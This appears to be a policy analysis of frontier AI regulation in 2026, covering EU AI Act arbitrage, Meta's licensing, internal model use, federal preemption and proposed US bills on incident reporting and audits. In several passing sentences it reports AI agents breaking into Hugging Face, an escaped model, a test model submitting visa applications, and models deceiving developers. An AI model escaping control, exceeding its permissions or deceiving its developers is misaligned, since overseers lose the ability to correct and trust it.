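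A newer case is Muse, Meta's app for an AI agent that does tasks such as booking trips. Meta launched it in the US in September 2026 and in the UK on November 24, according to IT之家's *Meta旗下AI智能体应用Muse登陆欧盟地区App Store* (2026). Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the EU launch on December 7. The UK shared all but the last 13 days of the EU's delay. The AI Act could explain those 13 days, but so could competition law or the work of adapting the app for more countries.

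### Frontier models with restricted access in 2026

Meta did not withhold Muse Spark, the model behind its new products, from the EU. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Meta announced the model on April 8, 2026. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which the AI Act requires, gives the date the model was placed on the EU market as "4/8/26", which is the same day if read in the American order.

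Most Europeans couldn't use some 2026 models. GovAI lists GPT-5.5 Cyber, GPT Rosalind and Claude Mythos, which their developers released only to selected organizations. But most American companies couldn't use these models either, so the restriction doesn't look like a response to EU law. GovAI suggests, based on such limits and the June export order, that US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

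These cases would look more like regulatory arbitrage if a developer released a model to all American customers but withheld it from Europeans, with no US order or privacy problem to explain the difference. No 2026 frontier model clearly fits that description.

### Meta's license terms

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the license for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people who live in the EU and companies with their main place of business there. Llama 3.2 and 3.3 have a similar restriction.

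The exclusion depends on where a company is based. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that a company based outside the EU may build a multimodal Llama model into a product and sell that product in the EU, even if developers in its EU office do the work. A start-up in Boston could therefore sell customers in Berlin a Llama 4 app that a Berlin start-up would not be allowed to build.

The license restriction was a weak way to avoid the AI Act, if that was Meta's aim, because the model still reaches the EU market inside other companies' products. The restriction also singles out multimodal models, a distinction that the Act's systemic-risk rules don't make. Meta put no such restriction on Llama 3.1, a text model whose largest version took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well above the EU threshold.

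Data protection law fits the pattern better than the AI Act does. GovAI found that models handling images, audio or video seemed to face greater barriers under data protection law than text models did. Meta also wrote the Llama 4 terms before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, which makes the Act a less likely explanation. However, the terms don't give a reason, so Meta's motive remains an inference.

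Meta seems to have dropped this approach for its latest open model. It released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard license that doesn't exclude any territory, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*.

In September, Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of the more capable Muse Spark 1.3. The Act gives open models some relief from its documentation rules, but Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that models with systemic risk do not qualify. Meta would therefore not gain that relief by publishing the weights of such a model. Constellation Research gives commercial reasons for Meta's changing policy, saying that Meta kept models closed to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, then returned to open ones as customers sought lower costs and more control.

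### Meta's refusal to sign the Code

Meta announced on July 18, 2025, that it would not sign the EU's Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025). Meta also said it shared other businesses' concerns about overreach, according to a Reuters report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

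Meta refused to sign the Code, but its duties under the Act are the same. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that a company that hasn't signed submit a gap analysis comparing its measures with the Code's, and warns that officials may ask for access to its models more often. Meta could still save money by testing less than the Code requires if it persuaded the AI Office that its tests were adequate.

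It is hard to tell from outside whether Meta really disagrees about the law or is trying to do less safety work, because what it tells the AI Office about its safety measures is largely confidential. The best public test would be a decision by the Office on whether Meta's evaluations meet Article 55.

Meta's refusal looks like more than caution. Signatories may withdraw at any time, so signing would not have committed the company permanently. If Meta objected only to the rules on copyright and transparency, it could also have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did.

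Other companies may simply not be complying. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the Dublin research lab AIAL, found 39 of the required summaries of training content by August 7 and estimated that another 20 were missing. Selling a model without a required summary breaks the rule, which is different from arranging a business so that the rule doesn't apply. The missing summaries also don't show whether the companies tested their models for dangerous capabilities.

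### Keeping a powerful model in-house

A company can also put off some duties by using a model internally without selling it. It can use a new model to write code and conduct AI research long before customers see it.

| Stage | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use with no plan to sell | Confidential summaries of any catastrophic-risk assessment, plus incident reports | Unsettled |
| Internal use before a planned EU launch | Same | Notice to the Commission, and a safety framework from signatories of the Code |
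| Access for selected customers | Public transparency report | Probably full duties if a customer is in the EU |
| General release | Public transparency report | Full duties, including a model report from signatories |

California's law is clearer about internal use, because the state can enforce a large developer's framework before the company sells anything.

EU law could demand more if it applies. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume an in-house model is outside the AI Act. The Commission's refusal to extend its internal-use exception to models with systemic risk supports that view. But a company that never intended to sell its model could rely on the Act's exclusion for research models, which no court has yet interpreted.

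Suppose a developer finishes a model in January 2027, uses it for its own research and releases it in September. During those eight months, California officials would receive summaries of any risk assessments of the model's internal use, but the public would receive nothing about it. If the developer planned to sell in the EU and had signed the Code, the AI Office would receive the developer's framework but might not see the model report until September.

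The reporting rules alone give the developer little reason to wait eight months, because a transparency report costs far less than the lost sales and the developer must write one eventually if it sells the model. The gap matters more when a company already wants to keep its best model for itself, because neither law then sets a firm deadline for telling the public about it.

Safety work can cause the same delay. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI said in August that its Astra model had reached a critical safety threshold and that it had paused some internal work until it could add stronger security controls. A company trying to exploit the gap would have kept using the model without pausing. To show arbitrage, investigators would need records showing that managers chose internal use to avoid a duty that begins at release.

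### Lobbying instead of moving

A developer can gain more by getting a law changed than by leaving the jurisdiction that passed it. Moving out of California doesn't remove a developer's duties in New York. A developer that persuades lawmakers to drop an audit requirement (California's dropped one from SB 53) avoids the audit and keeps its customers. Companies that want a single national rule can also support bills in Congress that would override state laws.

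Companies can also use a delayed launch as a bargaining tool. If voters complain that they can't get a product that Americans have, lawmakers may relax the rules that the company blames. This could give a company a reason to exaggerate a law's part in a delay. The evidence that companies use delays this way is circumstantial so far, because a company with a real legal problem would also blame the law.

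The EU postponed its high-risk rules, which shows that companies may gain relief without leaving a market. But the postponement isn't evidence that lobbying caused it, and the safety duties for frontier models stayed in place.

### Whether strict rules protect the largest companies

Some critics argue instead that leading developers welcome strict rules because their rivals will struggle to afford them. The obvious example is OpenAI's August request for a stronger SB 53, in which the company asked for safeguards it had already begun to pay for.

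The company also had reason to ask because its agents had just broken into Hugging Face and it needed to reassure regulators and investors. The request alone can't show which motive mattered most.

Safety rules could in principle put smaller companies at a disadvantage, because fixed compliance costs are a larger burden for them. But the revenue test in the US state laws exempts start-ups from most of the duties, so mid-sized developers are more likely to be disadvantaged. The AI Act has no revenue test for its systemic-risk duties, so a small company that trains a very large model could be affected more in Europe.

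Large companies also disagree about the Code. Meta refused to sign it even though it can afford to comply, and Google criticized it before signing. If strict rules reliably protected large developers, both companies should have welcomed them. A rule is more likely to help companies that already do what it requires, whatever their size.

Anthropic's position fits that explanation. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Amodei, the company's chief executive, called for third-party evaluators and for an antitrust waiver that would let competitors coordinate on safety. It notes that much of this was already law in Europe. Anthropic has signed the Code, so it normally needs outside evaluators for its new flagship models anyway, and a similar US rule would add relatively little burden. The waiver deserves more scrutiny, because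 an agreement among the leading companies to slow down could also make it harder for customers to get a better or cheaper model from one of them.

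## Federal attempts to replace the state laws

The Trump administration has opposed state AI regulation since 2025, yet SB 53 is still in force and the New York and Illinois laws will take effect on January 1 as planned. A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law under the US Constitution, but Congress has not passed such a federal law on frontier AI safety, and a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order.

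### The failed moratorium of 2025

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The provision risked breaking the Byrd rule, which keeps measures unrelated to the budget out of bills that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that the Senate Commerce Committee therefore rewrote it that June so that only states that complied with the moratorium could get money from the federal broadband program, BEAD. Under that version, California could have kept its AI laws by giving up the money.

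Congress dropped the moratorium. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) named SB 53, the RAISE Act and a Michigan bill as the most significant frontier proposals then before state legislatures, and two of them became law within six months.

The administration kept the idea of using federal money as leverage. According to CSIS, the administration used its July 2025 AI Action Plan to recommend limiting AI funding for states with burdensome rules and to ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to review state AI regulation.

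### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), on December 11, 2025. The order gave instructions to several agencies, which have carried them out unevenly.

| Instruction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: create a task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Created on January 9 |
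| Commerce Department: publish a list of "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | Missed the deadline |
| Commerce Department: make listed states ineligible for some broadband money | Notice due March 11, 2026 | No sign of withheld money by mid-June |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): explain when its own law overrides state rules on AI outputs | March 11, 2026 | Draft statement on July 1 |
| FCC: consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Cannot fall due until the list appears |
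| White House advisers: recommend legislation | None | Published on March 20, 2026 |

The FCC standard could have mattered most to frontier developers because under the order it was meant to override conflicting state reporting rules. But the FCC's deadline runs from publication of the Commerce list, so Commerce's delay has held up the FCC's work. The FCC regulates communications, so it would also have to show that Congress gave it power over AI developers.

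The order mentions Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination but not SB 53. It directs Commerce to look for laws that unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information, which could include SB 53 if a court found its disclosure requirements unconstitutional. The recommended legislation had to spare state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and the government's own use of AI, but frontier safety was not among the exceptions.

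The March recommendations asked Congress to override state laws that regulate AI development, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The recommendations have no legal force (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*).

### What an order can do to a state statute

An executive order directs federal officials, so the president can use one to have government lawyers sue California, but not to excuse a developer from filing an incident report there. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains that state laws remain in effect until a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

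Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* describes a process in which Commerce must first refer a law to the task force. However, the order's wording seems to let the task force challenge any state AI law that conflicts with federal policy, whether or not Commerce has listed it. Under either reading, a challenge succeeds only if a judge agrees with it.

Agencies face a similar limit. In its draft policy statement, the FTC argues that federal law implicitly overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In a policy statement, an agency explains how it interprets the law, but courts can interpret it differently. The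 FTC's theory would also have little effect on SB 53, which doesn't dictate a model's answers.

The order can affect enforcement most directly through grants. It asks agencies to consider requiring states that accept a grant to agree not to enforce their AI laws during the grant period. If California signed such an agreement, developers could avoid enforcement of SB 53 for a few years without any court ruling. But California could refuse, and agencies can attach only the conditions that Congress allows.

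### Colorado's law and the Justice Department

As of early December 2026, the federal government does not appear to have challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 in court. Its main intervention concerned Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which required companies to prevent discrimination by AI used in decisions such as mortgage lending and hiring. xAI sued over that law on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on April 24. The department argued that the law denied people equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between racial groups or sexes, while exempting algorithms meant to increase diversity.

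Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's complaint omitted the interstate commerce argument xAI had raised. The department's announcement also didn't mention the new task force. That may explain why the Associated Press still reported in June, in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), that the White House had given no sign of enforcing the order in court.

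No court ruled on the constitutional claims before Colorado changed its law. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14 that relies mainly on notices to consumers. The new law drops the mandatory bias audits and takes effect in January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026).

The case shows that a lawsuit can help weaken a state law without producing a precedent. The lawsuit's contribution is uncertain because the state had already postponed the law and its attorney general was skeptical of it. California's governor, by contrast, wants a stronger SB 53, and its attorney general is suing OpenAI. The equal protection argument also has no obvious use against laws about bioweapons and escaped models.

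### The interstate commerce argument

The executive order asserts that some state AI laws "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders". Frontier AI fits this argument fairly well, because a developer that changes a model to satisfy California usually changes it for customers in Texas too.

The Dormant Commerce Clause mainly forbids states to favor their own businesses, and SB 53 treats California developers no better than those in other states. Effects outside the state are rarely enough alone to invalidate a law. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. Those farmers had to rebuild barns, while SB 53 mostly requires developers to write documents and keep the promises in them.

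A challenger could still argue that the burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds the benefit to Californians. That would be hard to prove while three states ask for nearly the same framework, but easier if two states set incompatible safety tests for the same model.

### The compelled speech argument

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. According to the law firm Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War*, the task force is considering a compelled-speech argument against both Colorado's law and SB 53, on the theory that a model's outputs are speech. The theory fits Colorado's law better, because SB 53 regulates what the company publishes about its model rather than the model's outputs. Manatt calls the constitutional theories behind the federal strategy "powerful in the abstract but fragile or untested in application".

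A better version of the argument would focus on the frameworks. A developer might say that California forces it to publish opinions about how likely its product is to cause a catastrophe, which is disputed. It could cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the federal appeals court for the western states found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech.

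California could reply that courts give states more room to require factual information about a company's own products. Test results and security procedures are closer to facts than to opinions. xAI made a related argument against AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data. A court refused to suspend that law, and xAI's appeal was pending when Jenner & Block wrote about it. A win for the state would help it defend SB 53 but would not settle the question, because a risk assessment involves more judgment than a summary of training data does.

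Confidential incident reports should be the easiest part to defend, since companies in many industries file accident reports with regulators. A court could conceivably strike down mandatory publication and leave the 72-hour reporting deadline in place.

### Voluntary testing and the White House accord

The federal government has no AI safety statute and relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily. After Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model in April 2026, the White House briefly considered requiring a review before release, according to CSIS. But the order Trump signed in June created only a voluntary framework for companies to give the government early access to their models.

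The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, has agreements to evaluate models before release with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but not with Meta. These agreements let federal experts test models themselves, which no state law allows state officials to do. But no statute gives CAISI the right to require a test, and a developer that agrees to one must still publish its own risk summary in California.

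On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump has called it "morally binding", but it has no penalty for companies that break it.

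The companies added dates in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each will form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a board committee review. The auditors would therefore start a year before Illinois requires them, although the accord sets no date for finishing their work.

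The Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the accord. It adopted its charter on October 15 and gave itself 120 days, until February 12, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force warned companies against "delayed notification" of incidents after an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. The force plans a reporting system that would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, but it discussed no new rules at its first meeting.

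That system could eventually affect state law if California or New York accepted compliance with its rules in place of compliance with their own incident-reporting rules. Each state would have to make that choice itself.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft on June 4. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and let state attorneys general enforce the federal version.

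The replacement rules would have resembled the state laws. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish a framework on catastrophic risk, model security and internal use, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) adds that the draft would have made CAISI permanent by statute, with a director to oversee evaluations.

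Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident was broader than the states' in covering events that caused no harm, but narrower in leaving out models that deceive their developers. A developer might have had to report an escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but perhaps not a model that quietly deceived people inside the company.

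In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so much state law. The draft would also have displaced AB 2013.

### The FRONTIER Act before and after its revision

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer. To fall into any of them, a developer must have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

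| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Compute alone | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Also a framework, registration and a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Also continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

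The spending test would cover a start-up that has raised billions but earns $100 million a year. State laws exempt such a company from most duties. The test would leave out a retailer with huge revenue that trained one frontier model for $200 million.

Unlike auditors under the Illinois law, the verifiers would judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on a new finding. Federal officials could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through this process, a limit that might have ruled out an improvised measure like the June export order.

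The July bill also barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. According to the bill's summary, this clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, although the word "new" could suggest that existing laws would survive. The June draft had a three-year limit, but the summary of the July bill mentions none. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favored the bill, stressed that it generally left states in charge of how people deploy and use AI.

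Trahan published a revised version on November 19 that reverses the approach to state law. The federal act would override weaker state rules but leave more protective ones in force, which Trahan calls "floor preemption". Obernolte has not formally joined this version, so the bill may have lost its main Republican sponsor because of the change.

### Three bills that leave stronger state laws alone

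*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| | Who evaluates the model | Standard for release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers | No binding federal safety standards | Revised House bill |
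| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Government approval before release | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the company | Government safety standards | House discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The revised FRONTIER Act keeps the original bill's focus on transparency, audits and incident reports. The MONITOR Act is a licensing law, so a developer that published every document California requires could still have to wait for permission to sell its model.

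The SAFE AI Act would change developers' work more than either. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, closing a gap that lets companies keep unreleased models largely out of public view. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of these measures would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

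Neither newer bill would displace stronger state reporting rules. A developer would still have to notify New York and Illinois of a critical safety incident within 72 hours, whatever incident duties the bills created.

None of the proposals is close to becoming law. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that haven't passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control the House, which improves the prospects for a federal minimum standard, but Trump could veto whatever Congress passes.

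### How a floor and a ceiling would change the binding rule

A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling also stops them from requiring more. For example, if Congress required developers to report deception or loss of control to a federal office within a hypothetical seven days, even if nobody was hurt, a state could set a shorter deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling.

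| Event in 2027 | State laws alone | With a federal floor | With a federal ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model deceives its developer in a way that meets the states' definition | 72 hours to New York and Illinois, 15 days to California | 72 hours to New York and Illinois, 7 days to the federal office | 7 days to the federal office |
| A model escapes without deceiving its developer or hurting anyone | No report | 7 days to the federal office | 7 days to the federal office |

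In the first case, the ceiling more than doubles the time a developer has to report. In the second, both versions create a duty where the states have none, so a ceiling can be stricter than the laws it replaces. The July FRONTIER Act would also have allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. SB 53 doesn't specify whether each day counts separately.

The table assumes that a floor is applied one rule at a time. If a court compared whole laws instead, it would have to decide whether New York's short deadline makes its act "more protective" than a federal act with a longer deadline and a wider definition. A good bill would specify which comparison applies and who makes it. Otherwise, a developer might have to obey both rules for years while waiting for an answer.

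Which state laws a federal ceiling covers matters as much as how strict the ceiling is. The June draft covered laws on AI development in general, so it could have removed a state rule without putting a federal one in its place. The July bill covered only three subjects and preserved laws that apply to businesses generally. California could have continued its unfair competition and nuisance case against OpenAI under that bill, but it might have been unable to use a breach of SB 53 to prove an unlawful business practice.

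If the June draft had taken effect on March 1, 2027, its temporary ban would have run until March 2030, and Illinois could not have required its first audits in 2028 as planned. The ban would probably have suspended the state laws rather than repealed them, so they could have applied again if Congress let it expire. None of these bills would change a developer's obligations under EU law.

### One national rule or state experiments

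The executive order's main argument for a national rule is that 50 sets of regulations make compliance difficult, "particularly for start-ups". This argument is weak against the frontier laws, because only three states have them and most start-ups are exempt from the heaviest duties. It is stronger against future laws, since each new state could add its own filing office and fee even if it copied California's text.

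Federal expertise is a better reason to replace the state laws. The federal government can combine model tests with intelligence about foreign hackers or weapons programs, and one well-staffed evaluator should do better work than several small state offices. Trahan's office argued in June that federal agencies could run transparency, audit and whistleblower rules better than the states. The sponsors of the July bill also promised developers clear rules and uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

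The case for letting states act rests partly on Congress's inaction. Brad Carson, the president of ARI and a former Democratic congressman, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that state lawmakers had been a backstop on technology while Congress stalled. Support for state action also crosses party lines. Legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, including some from Republicans, and the Illinois bill passed almost unanimously.

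CSIS adds that Congress can learn from the approaches states have already tried. The bills that passed are good evidence of what lawmakers will accept, but not of what prevents accidents. California has yet to publish its first annual figures on incidents, and the first audit in Illinois won't happen until 2028. A federal ceiling in 2027 would end the audit experiment before anyone knew whether it worked.

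Congress could remove much of the duplicate paperwork without setting a ceiling on state rules. The July FRONTIER Act would have let state attorneys general sign up to receive the reports that developers file with the federal regulator. A federal floor could include the same arrangement and require states to accept the federal filing in place of a separate state one. New York could then keep its 72-hour deadline, and a developer would meet it by sending one report to the federal regulator.
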